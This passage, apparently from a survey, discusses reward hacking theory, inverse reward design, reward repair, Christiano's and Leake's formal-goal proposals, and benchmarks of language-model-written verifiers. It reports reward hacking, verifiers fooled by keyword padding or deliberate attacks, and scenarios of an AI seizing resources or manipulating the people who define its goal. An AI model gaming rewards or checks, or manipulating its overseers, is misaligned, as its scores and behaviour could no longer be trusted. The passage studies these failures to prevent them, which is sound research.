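The situation is better if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the reward function itself. They required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this condition is too weak and also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

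A set of two policies shows why. Every proxy either keeps their true order and is equivalent to the true reward function, reverses it and is hackable, or ties them and is trivial. The same is true whenever the visit counts lie on a line, because the order along the line depends on a single plus or minus sign. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the correction minor because most sets of policies meet the extra condition.

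The corrected theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one an author writes may still be hackable. A search over deterministic programs of limited length also chooses from a finite set, but that set is enormous, and adding policies to a set can make more proxies hackable, never fewer.

### What the theorem says little about

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as much as the reverse. In their example, a robot might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would make the dishwashing reward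 hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to find it.

Bounding the size of the errors gives a more useful guarantee. If the proxy return of every policy is within $b$ of its true return, the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return at most $2b$ below the best possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a related bound for simulators, which a lot of scoring code uses to run candidates. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, planning looks about ten steps ahead, and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001. Then one policy's return can't be more than 0.1 higher than another's in the simulator and also more than 0.1 lower in the real environment. At a hundred steps, this limit rises from 0.1 to 10, so small errors matter much more in long tasks.

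Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. They built the proxies to study hacking, so this result doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. Skalse and colleagues describe published cases in which the proxy and true returns rose together at first, but then the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize further.

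### Examples, reward models and a fixed target

Objectives specified through examples or learned rewards can have the same problems. If examples of good grid management never include a change of threshold, the system has to infer whether changing one is acceptable. A reward model also receives limited inputs, and the people who trained it may have missed the same facts. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

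An advantage of scoring code is that the gap between the score and the intended goal stays fixed, and people can argue about it. An engineer can point to the line that counts outages and object that it rewards looser thresholds. With a reward model, she would first have to find the preference by experiment, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and that preference might change when the model is retrained.

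The disadvantage is that an optimizer gets a fixed target, and a loophole stays open until someone edits the code. A reward model with frozen weights has the same problem, and Marklund and colleagues analyse both together. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. If the designer conveys her preferences in a message of $k$ bits, which could be a file of scoring code, avoiding catastrophe requires at least

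$$k \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

$V^\dagger$ is the lowest average value that still counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and spread of the true value when an agent maximizes an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. The $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how different two biased coins are when their chances of heads are $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. The factor $1/p$ is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. $p$ is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach, averaged over possible environments.

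The size of the bound depends on the numbers that go into it. With coins of 0.5 and 0.01 and a $p$ of one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which would fit in a large program. Marklund and colleagues get an impractically large figure for the coding agent because they treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and they suggest the objective would need millions or billions of these records.

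The paper also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences have much more structure, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes, and the paper argues that $p$ would still be tiny. That depends on the groups being narrow. If a group were as broad as "the grid stays up", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and $p$ would be close to 1.

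The same paper proves that a modest amount of information can be enough if the agent optimizes less hard. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits, some proxy and some level of optimization give a better result than using no information. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or penalizing a model for drifting from a reference model. But a weaker optimizer also misses some good solutions.

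### Reading the reward as evidence

A designer could respond by trying to write down her complete goal, as a few researchers have proposed. The main alternative is to treat the scoring code as evidence about the goal rather than as its definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes why that makes sense. It assumes that a designer with enough time could specify her preferences exactly, but that one with almost no time is uncertain which specification represents them. What she writes in that little time is therefore evidence about her preferences, but not conclusive evidence.

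*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt and grass, preferably staying on the dirt. She never thinks about lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. The robot later encounters lava, to which her reward function assigns an arbitrary value.

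The method starts from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. A reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is then

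$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ sets how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some weights $w$ are the ones she wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

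$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up how well every reward Alice might have written would have done if $w$ were correct. This keeps weights from becoming more probable just because they assign high reward to everything. Calculating the sum exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so the experiments used approximations.

Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward she writes. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

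That uncertainty is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step on dirt. It can cross three squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt. Alice's code happens to give lava a weight of 0, and the robot considers weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely.

| How the robot evaluates a route | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
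| Alice's weights, taken literally | −3 | −8 |
| Average over the possible weights | −3 | −8 |
| Worst of the possible weights | −23 | −8 |

Averaging over the possible weights gives the same decision as reading the code literally, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot that treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, using a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer's reward came from 1,000 samples each of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot ran into lava less often than one that took the reward literally, and it did about as well with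 these raw numbers as in an easier version with terrain labels. All the methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for a target.

A variant tested reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps some squares read as grass on one sensor and as a target on the other. Alice's reward did not specify which sensor she meant to rely on, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

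The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The method also requires the true reward to be close to some weighted sum of the available features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that these features are hand-coded or learned by another technique. The model of Alice's mistakes is simple too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention systematic biases as future work. Booth and colleagues later found one such bias in most of their participants.

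Treating code as evidence also loses some of the advantage of using code. Alice's function still returns one score for every route, but the robot's choices now depend on its prior beliefs, its list of possible rewards, its model of her test environment and its attitude to risk. Anyone who approves the function has to approve these too.

### Repairing a reward with feedback

When the written reward gives no evidence about something, the designer can provide more. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the human-written proxy and add a learned correction $g$, which is a neural network:

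$$\hat r = r_{\mathrm{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. A person says which of two recorded runs is better, and the method then fits the correction to all the answers so far.

One run from each of the earlier policies, A and B, illustrates the fitting. The table gives their proxy and true returns. The usual statistical model of preferences converts the proxy returns of 5 and 7 into a 12% chance that a person prefers A, but the true returns are 10 and 6, so the person will almost certainly choose A. The correction could raise A's proxy return or lower B's. The method penalizes changes to the preferred run, so it mostly lowers B's. If B's falls to 4, the predicted chance of preferring A rises to 73%. The repaired returns of 5 and 4 are still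 far from the true returns of 10 and 6, but they are in the right order.

Another penalty discourages changes to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both penalties reflect the idea that most bad proxies reward a few kinds of behaviour too much. They fade over the rounds, in case a particular proxy is wrong in some other way.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws in the proxy:

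| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Worse health for the patient in return for savings |
| Driving a group of cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | The cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge |
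| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Makes dry tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Some tomatoes never get water |

The comparison methods included learning a reward from preferences alone, learning a correction without the two penalties, and keeping the policy close to the reference policy. Over three training runs per task, repair matched or beat all of them by the end. After two updates, it was well ahead on every task except highway driving, where it tied with learning from preferences alone. Its final policies also outperformed the reference policies, and it still worked when the reference policy was random.

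A program simulated the feedback by generating preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting enough judgements from experts would have been too expensive. The results show that the correction can recover a goal when the feedback reflects it, but not that a doctor could reliably compare two recordings of 5,760 insulin decisions each. A person comparing recordings can also miss whatever the recordings leave out.

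Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for idealized, error-free feedback. Once further updates stop changing the trained policy, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired reward is unhackable relative to those two policies. But a stronger optimizer may find other policies, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When they trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held steady or improved in the pandemic and highway tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

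## Attempts to write a complete goal as a program

A few researchers have tried to write down the complete goal in advance, as a mathematical definition precise enough to count as a program. They define a process for working out what is valuable, rather than listing everything people value, and make the result of that process the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

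The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a detailed attempt to write a complete goal as a program in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote that he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

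### A person, a computer and a number

Christiano's definition starts with detailed recordings of one person's brain, then searches for the simplest model that fits them, called H. A program that only stored the recordings would be very long, so the search should favour one that captures how her brain works. Such a program also determines how she would respond to things she never experienced. The recordings could supply much of the information that Marklund and colleagues think a safe objective needs.

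The second part, T, is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed. Christiano explains in the discussion thread *Formalizing value extrapolation* that Python with unlimited memory would be enough. The definition connects H to T, so the simulated person can write programs and read the results for as long as she likes. Christiano expects she would soon create pleasant surroundings and some company, such as copies of herself or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they would work out what should be done.

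At the end, the process outputs a number U between 0 and 1, and the AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Unlike most scoring code, this definition takes no candidate as input. The AI's behaviour affects U only because the simulated people can simulate the real world with the AI in it and choose the number according to what the AI does there. For example, they could choose a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better-designed system. In principle this also answers the argument from limited inputs, since people with an unlimited computer could look up any fact about the world that mattered to them.

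### Beliefs about a number that nobody can compute

Nobody could run this program, but Christiano argues that nobody needs to. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U with the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but infeasible to compute exactly. We still know that this number is greater than a million, and the prime number theorem implies that about one in every $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ whole numbers in the range is prime.

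People can predict, without simulating anyone, that a thoughtful person would disapprove of torture. An AI could have well-founded beliefs about U in the same way. If it can reason as well as people can, it will expect torture to lower U and will avoid it.

An agent may be able to use a utility function it can't calculate, if it can read the function's definition. Suppose the function is 1 if anyone ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody ever does. No amount of waiting can confirm a 0, but the agent can easily work out that pressing the button produces a 1. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* notes that the opposing view, that an agent has to calculate its utility function to use it, is especially appealing if the agent can only call the function and search for high values.

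### A question that nobody asked

Tamsin Leake proposed a different definition, the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It begins with a real exchange. A computer generates a large file of random text, called the question, and a person opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The AI starts work only after this, and its goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else.

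Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* expresses this as a formula. The formula runs through possible universes, each a computation, and gives simpler ones more weight. It does four things within each universe.

1. **Locating the question.** The formula searches for pairs of functions. One function splits a state of the world into the question's bits and everything else, and the other puts the two back together. If the world were the string 0110 1101 0011 and the question were 1101, the first function would return 1101 and the eight remaining bits.
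2. **Replacing it.** The second function inserts a different question of the same length. Replacing 1101 with 0000 gives 0110 0000 0011. In the real case, the new text might be "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros.
3. **Finding the answer.** The formula follows the altered world forward in time and looks for an answer that carries a signature. This is a long string that people can compute in advance but the AI cannot. The functions that extract the answer must not have time to compute it either, because otherwise they could invent a signed answer instead of finding one.
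4. **Using the answer.** The formula interprets the answer as mathematics. If the result is a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions, it counts. Otherwise the formula discards it.

The formula then combines the scores from all the universes and locations, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI chooses the action it expects to score best.

A day is a short time to settle what an AI should do, so in Leake's first version the person can pass her notes on as the next question. This can repeat through a long chain of hypothetical days, until she marks an answer as final.

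Orthogonal, the organisation where Leake and Persson did this work, plans to combine a formal goal such as QACI with an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. Whether training could produce such an AI is a separate problem.

### Diamonds, ghosts and other things outside the program

A program operates on data, but most goals concern things in the world. This hardly matters in a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a player whose game is a function from button presses to pixels, so everything he needs is in its inputs and outputs. A machine that acts in the physical world has no such function to work with.

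Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, illustrated the difficulty with a machine told to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. A programmer could measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This works as long as the machine models the world as a list of atoms. If the machine later adopts a better theory, in which the basic entities are quantum fields, its new model contains no list of atoms for the code to count. A person or a rule then has to decide which patterns in the fields are carbon.

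Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. For small models with a finite number of states, he proposed searching for a probabilistic translation between the old states and the new ones that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. The old utilities then carry over:

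$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

Suppose a lamp in the old model is either on, worth 1, or off, worth 0. The new model adds a flickering state. If the best translation treats flickering as "on" with probability 0.7, a flickering lamp is worth 0.7.

The weakness of this method is that it matches behaviour rather than what the designer cares about. If two old states behave as mirror images of each other, a translation that swaps them fits just as well, even if one was worth 1 and the other 0. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses mass as an example of how a concept can also split. When physicists adopted special relativity, Newton's single quantity corresponded to two, one that changes with speed and one that doesn't. Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that human concepts fit awkwardly at best, and adds that nobody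 can give a direct example because humans could not have thought of one.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) attributes the difficulty to human values themselves. People care about latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they do not observe directly. A woman who wants her friend to be happy can only infer the happiness from smiles and words. To act on her wish, an AI has to find what corresponds to "my friend's happiness" in the world or in its own, quite different model. Sometimes nothing corresponds to what a person wants. If the woman wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace and there are no ghosts, a more accurate understanding of physics will not help the AI decide what to do.

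These problems explain much of the design of both proposals. Orthogonal considers diamond the wrong target, and a harder one than alignment, because the programmer would have to identify it in physics in a way that still works if physical theory changes. QACI only has to identify strings of bits with a causal connection to a person. If that person wanted to maximise diamond, her answers would tell the AI to do so, and she would decide what counted as diamond. Christiano's definition also leaves such decisions to the simulated person. She has the latent variables that Wentworth describes and can revise them as she learns.

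Some of the problem remains, because a text file is also a high-level concept. Physically, it is a pattern of charges in a chip. QACI searches for functions that extract this pattern, and does so across all the universes it considers rather than in the AI's current model. A new physical theory therefore changes the weights of the universes but leaves the goal defined. This works only if the real universe is among them. Leake and Persson sketch their universes as computations on a quantum version of a Turing machine, and if physics turned out not to work that way, de Blanc's crisis would return.

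In Christiano's version, the simulated people have to find the real world from inside their computer. A commenter in *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that they could. He expected any map of the world derived purely from abstract reasoning to fail, and thought the solution had to include making observations.

### Whether the formula finds the right person

Christiano (2011) described the main danger in *Hazards for formal specifications*, some months before he published his proposal. Definitions of a person often rely on the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour, but if the universe has a short description, that program may describe the universe instead. Under the usual measure of simplicity, each extra bit halves a program's weight. If a stand-alone model of her brain took a million bits and the laws of physics plus her location took a thousand, the second program would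 outweigh the first by a factor of $2^{999{,}000}$.

A hostile civilisation with enough computing power could run its own copy of the experiment and control the results. If its copy had a simpler description than the original, the formula would pick out the copy, and that civilisation would choose the AI's goal.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano partly answers a related worry, that minds are fragile and a slightly wrong model of one would be useless. He argues that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions and the recordings quickly rule it out. This argument addresses bad models of the person's brain, but not an attacker, whose copy would fit the recordings perfectly.

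QACI starts from whole universes, so the first hazard is a deliberate part of its method. It has some protection against the second. When several states of the world contain the right bits, the formula gives priority to those closest in time to the ones it has already located, which is meant to stop attackers from planting their own copies. The AI also receives large files of observations, such as its own code and a copy of Wikipedia, that help it identify its world.

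Wrong locations will still be common. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that a function which extracts the question correctly in one world would return garbage in nearly all others. The hope is that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. Many failures are harmless. For example, if a pair of functions finds a backup copy of the question, replacing that copy doesn't change the file the person reads. She responds to the original random text, and the formula will almost certainly discard her response because it isn't a scoring function.

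A wrong location that does produce a valid scoring function is more serious. Suppose two locations remain, with these weights and scores:

| Source of the answer | Weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended person | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| An impostor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The AI would choose A, as the person wants. If the two weights were swapped, the averages would be 0.42 and 0.56, and the AI would choose B. Leake and Persson give reasons to expect the intended person to have more weight, but they don't estimate how much more.

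Both proposals ask the person what should happen, which avoids having to infer her preferences from her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why inference, though it looks simpler, is difficult. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Observing more games doesn't settle which is true, and neither does favouring simple explanations.

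### Whether to trust the deliberation

The person's answer is useful only if she reasons well, and commenters on Christiano's proposal thought of many ways she might not. One compared her to a kidnap victim who must spend her life in a box answering a moral question, and said she might give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would control her surroundings and could have company. Another commenter thought this control was dangerous because she could fill her world with pleasures and put off the question forever. A third thought that creating a society of simulated people, while keeping everyone's values from drifting, was far too hard for one person.

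Christiano noted that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, and might then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If her values are partly selfish, she might direct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones. She might also refuse, on moral grounds, to search for the real Earth by simulating huge numbers of worlds, because some would be full of suffering.

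If she simulates the AI before choosing U, it could behave in ways that lead her to define a goal that is easy to satisfy. One commenter replied that the deliberation should take no input from the AI and shouldn't simulate it or any other dangerous system. Christiano thought that the simulated people would eventually have to consider the AI's behaviour, because that is how they control it, but only once they were powerful enough to do so safely.

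*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the mathematics hides ethical choices. Someone has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even hunger raises a question, since it makes people less charitable but may also be part of why they feel empathy. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raised a similar concern about a rival design, that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, including what earns them status.

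These choices would matter less if nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after enough thought. According to the blog post, this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. Christiano relies on a more modest hope and recommends describing values indirectly, with an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", because such a target is much less fragile than a direct description. An imperfect person could still pass the problem to wiser successors if she is good enough to choose them.

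In QACI, the person lives in the real world and thinks for only one ordinary day at a time, so she has little time to go mad or for her values to drift. Errors can still build up over a long chain of days. She can also tell that she is hypothetical, because the real file contains random text and hers contains a sensible question.

### Whether a real system could reason about it

One commenter tested Christiano's claim about reasoning by replacing the brain recordings in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which no practical computation can recover the original. The revised definition first uses its unlimited computer to recover the recordings by trying every possibility, so U is the same number as before. People can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI that has only the formula can't work this out, because the hash looks like noise.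 So designers cannot assume that an AI will reach every conclusion about U that people can.

Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting other people, and then use their models or ask them. The commenter wondered what it could ask, given that nobody had formalised words like "torture". This objection is weaker now than it was in 2012, because language models handle such words well. The AI would still have to connect the formula to the person those words are about. QACI is meant to help with this by including a full explanation of the plan and a copy of a language model among the AI's observations.

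An AI that eventually understood its goal might do damage first, by taking over large parts of the world to get enough computing power before it had worked out that the simulated people would object. Another commenter thought an AI clever enough to see that it should take over would also see that it should avoid destroying anything. He was more worried that, with realistic computing power, the AI would be unable to do anything at all.

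Christiano later moved away from hypothetical people, partly because he was unsure whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract definition. He preferred to define values through what real people conclude while an AI keeps them safe. Real people should be easier for the AI to predict, but it acts in the same world as they do and could manipulate their conclusions. Leake's design avoids that problem because the person gives her real answer before the AI starts.

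### Reading a definition that nobody can run

Both definitions are open to inspection in the sense that most of the objections above came from people who had read one of them. Christiano saw this as a merit. He wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he had laid out, but that a precise definition lets people state concrete objections.

Both definitions are also unfinished as published. Leake and Persson believe that theirs has "most critical details filled in", but they describe what the signature function must do without supplying one, and they leave open how to combine scores. Christiano's process might never produce a number, because the simulated person could start a computation that runs for ever. He suggests letting her safely run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But she must eventually be able to run computations of any length, so no fixed limit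 can protect her completely.

The verdicts of Christiano's definition are much harder to inspect than those of the factoring puzzle, where a reader at least knows that only divisors pass. A reader of the definition knows only that U will be high if a certain person, after extremely long reflection, would want it to be. The usual checks don't help, because nobody can run the definition on a trivial answer or search for bad candidates that pass.

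What the person would want depends on the brain recordings, which no reader can interpret. Substituting another person's recordings could change every verdict without changing any of the readable text. In this respect the recordings resemble the weights of a reward model, although they come from someone people can meet and question.

QACI allows a more direct check. Its designers could give the person a real question, wait a day and read her answer. This would test how well she answers, but not whether the formula would find her.

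## Scoring code that language models write or take part in

Few people try to write down a complete goal. Most describe a single task in words, and increasingly a language model writes the scoring code from that description. The code can add requirements the author never intended or omit ones she stated. It still returns scores when it contains these errors, so researchers check it on candidates whose correct scores they already know.

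### Rewards written in rounds

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write reward functions for simulated control tasks. The model received a description of the task and the source code of the environment. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model wrote several reward functions.
2. The system trained on each one in the simulator and measured how well the result did the task.
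3. It added the best reward function, with a summary of its results, to the model's instructions.
4. It kept that function if it beat the best one from earlier rounds.

The rounds were necessary because the first attempt sometimes failed to run, and code that ran could still produce poor behaviour. Task-specific hints might have improved the first attempt, but they would not have carried over to new tasks.

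The measure in the second step, called the fitness function, was an input to the system, so the language model could check its translation against an independent statement of the task. But if a fitness function ignored wasted energy, no number of rounds would correct a reward that encouraged waste. Many tasks also come without a fitness function.

### Verifiers written from the instruction alone

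*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models without that kind of help. Each model wrote a verifier for each of 222 tasks, given the instruction and environment that a solver would get. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden candidates, which included valid solutions in several forms, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

They report two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of valid candidates that a verifier passes, and the true-negative rate is the share of invalid candidates that it rejects. One task, about cancelling a booking, had 7 valid candidates and 20 invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote a verifier for it in each of two harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's calls and tools:

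| Harness | Valid candidates passed | Invalid candidates rejected | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 7 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Pi | 7 of 7 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |

The first verifier classifies 20 of the 27 candidates correctly (74%), although it accepts none of the successful ones. The benchmark's main score avoids this problem by adding the two rates and subtracting 100, which gives the first verifier 0 and the second 100. The first verifier failed because it required the raw text of each tool call to be valid JSON, which the task did not require.

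All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid candidates than at accepting valid ones. Their true-positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their true-negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, 62.1. The models did best on tasks that only required checking tool calls, where they passed 79.2% of valid candidates on average. On tasks that required checking the resulting state of a database or another environment, they passed 27.7%.

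Verifiers that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the records of nine models. Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to a single unnecessary condition. In a shopping task with three office items, one verifier identified office items with a keyword list that omitted headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid candidates. In a banking task, another verifier rejected all nine because its list of allowed tools left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes.

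The models could test their verifiers on their own candidates, but these tests often shared the verifier's mistake. In the banking task, the agent's trial solution didn't use the missing query. The solution also failed to run because the agent had used up its budget for running code. The agent submitted the verifier anyway. A better test would vary something the instruction leaves open and check that the candidate still passes.

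A verifier that rejects everything is useless for training because every answer earns the same score, but anyone with one known solution can detect it. A verifier that rejects only some valid methods is harder to notice, and training with it would steer a model away from those methods. Verifiers also accept wrong answers. Those that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the Pi harness accepted 13.5% of the deliberate attacks, more than enough for a search to exploit.

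Verifiers that people write can also be faulty. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of 267 tasks taken from existing benchmarks because the benchmarks' own scoring materials had defects. In 35 of those 45, the scoring code counted skipped tests as passes.

### Supplying what the description leaves out

A description usually relies on knowledge that its author takes for granted. If a customer asks an agent for a refund, company policy may require the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards, even if the task mentions neither. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, gave a coding agent three kinds of help with writing verifiers:

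- **An evidence header** listed what the verifier would be able to read when it ran, such as the agent's messages and the database before and after.
- **A library of domain rules** contained 19,603 entries, which the agent could search for those that applied.
- **Nine authoring principles** covered matters such as judging outcomes instead of methods, and making each check as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong.

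The header also ranked the evidence. Whenever the database was relevant, it took precedence over what the agent wrote, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. If none of the listed evidence could show whether a candidate met a requirement, the verifier's author had to declare that requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it. These declarations give readers an explicit list of what the translation leaves out.

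Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the candidates are valid, a verifier that agrees with 90% of the official verdicts scores 0.8. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one. On τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, removing one kind of help at a time gave these results:

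| Help given to the agent | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.787 |
| No evidence header | 0.726 |
| No domain rules | 0.472 |
| No authoring principles | 0.250 |
| None | 0.563 |

The domain rules made a large difference and the header made a small one. But an agent given the header and rules without the principles did much worse than an agent with no help, because it wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates. Extra information about a task improved the verifier only when the agent also had guidance on how strict to be.

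The header helped more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Removing it lowered kappa from 0.741 to 0.579, mainly because the number of candidates without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. Agreement on the other candidates barely changed.

The τ²-bench figures probably overstate how much a library of rules would help elsewhere. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark and the banking rules from the titles of its policy documents, so someone had already written down much of what was missing. Zhang and colleagues had also used these tasks to develop Veritas. On two benchmarks added after finalizing its design, Veritas beat the best of seven ordinary harnesses by 0.07 to 0.08. But Codex did better than Veritas with GPT-5.6-sol as the model on all three execution-scored benchmarks where they could compare the two.

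### Verifiers that ignore the answer

Some generated verifiers don't check the task at all. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks. Each agent wrote about 50 tasks and a verifier, and tried to rank ten AI models in the same order as the original benchmark. The agent could see the original results for seven of the models.

In one submission, GPT-5.4 included a task to write a function that merges overlapping intervals, so that (1,3) and (2,4) become (1,4). GPT-5.4 also wrote a sensible reference answer, which called for a correct algorithm, valid code and an explanation of the running time, but the verifier never used it. The verifier had scoring rules for only six branches, and this task was in none of them, so every non-empty answer got 0.1. All ten models received that score. A code-review task in the same submission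 had the same fault.

The tasks that did have scoring rules sometimes had weak ones. One task was to fix a function that returned a repeated value instead of its position. The verifier gave 0.45 for certain words in the explanation and another 0.45 for code containing the text `return i`, without running the code. Overall, the submission ordered 47% of model pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

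Claude Opus 4.7 produced a subtler version of the same fault. Its verifier stored some judgements under the names of the task and the model. If the same model later gave a different answer to the same task, the verifier reused the old judgement.

All of this code ran and returned scores. The framework's automatic checks required enough tasks, enough collected answers and a ranking that it could compare with the original, but they did not test whether a score depended on the answer. Scoring two very different answers to each task would expose the constant 0.1 and the stored judgements, but not a verifier that rewards keywords. Zhu and colleagues tested one such verifier by submitting the expected keywords with irrelevant padding and a function that did nothing, and this nonsense scored highly.

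### Proofs of the written statement

People and language models also translate descriptions into formal specifications. Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean writing a program along with a proof that it meets such a specification, and their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. One is for a program that adds two binary numbers, represented as lists of digits with the smallest place first. The program must return a list of zeros and ones whose value equals the sum of the inputs.

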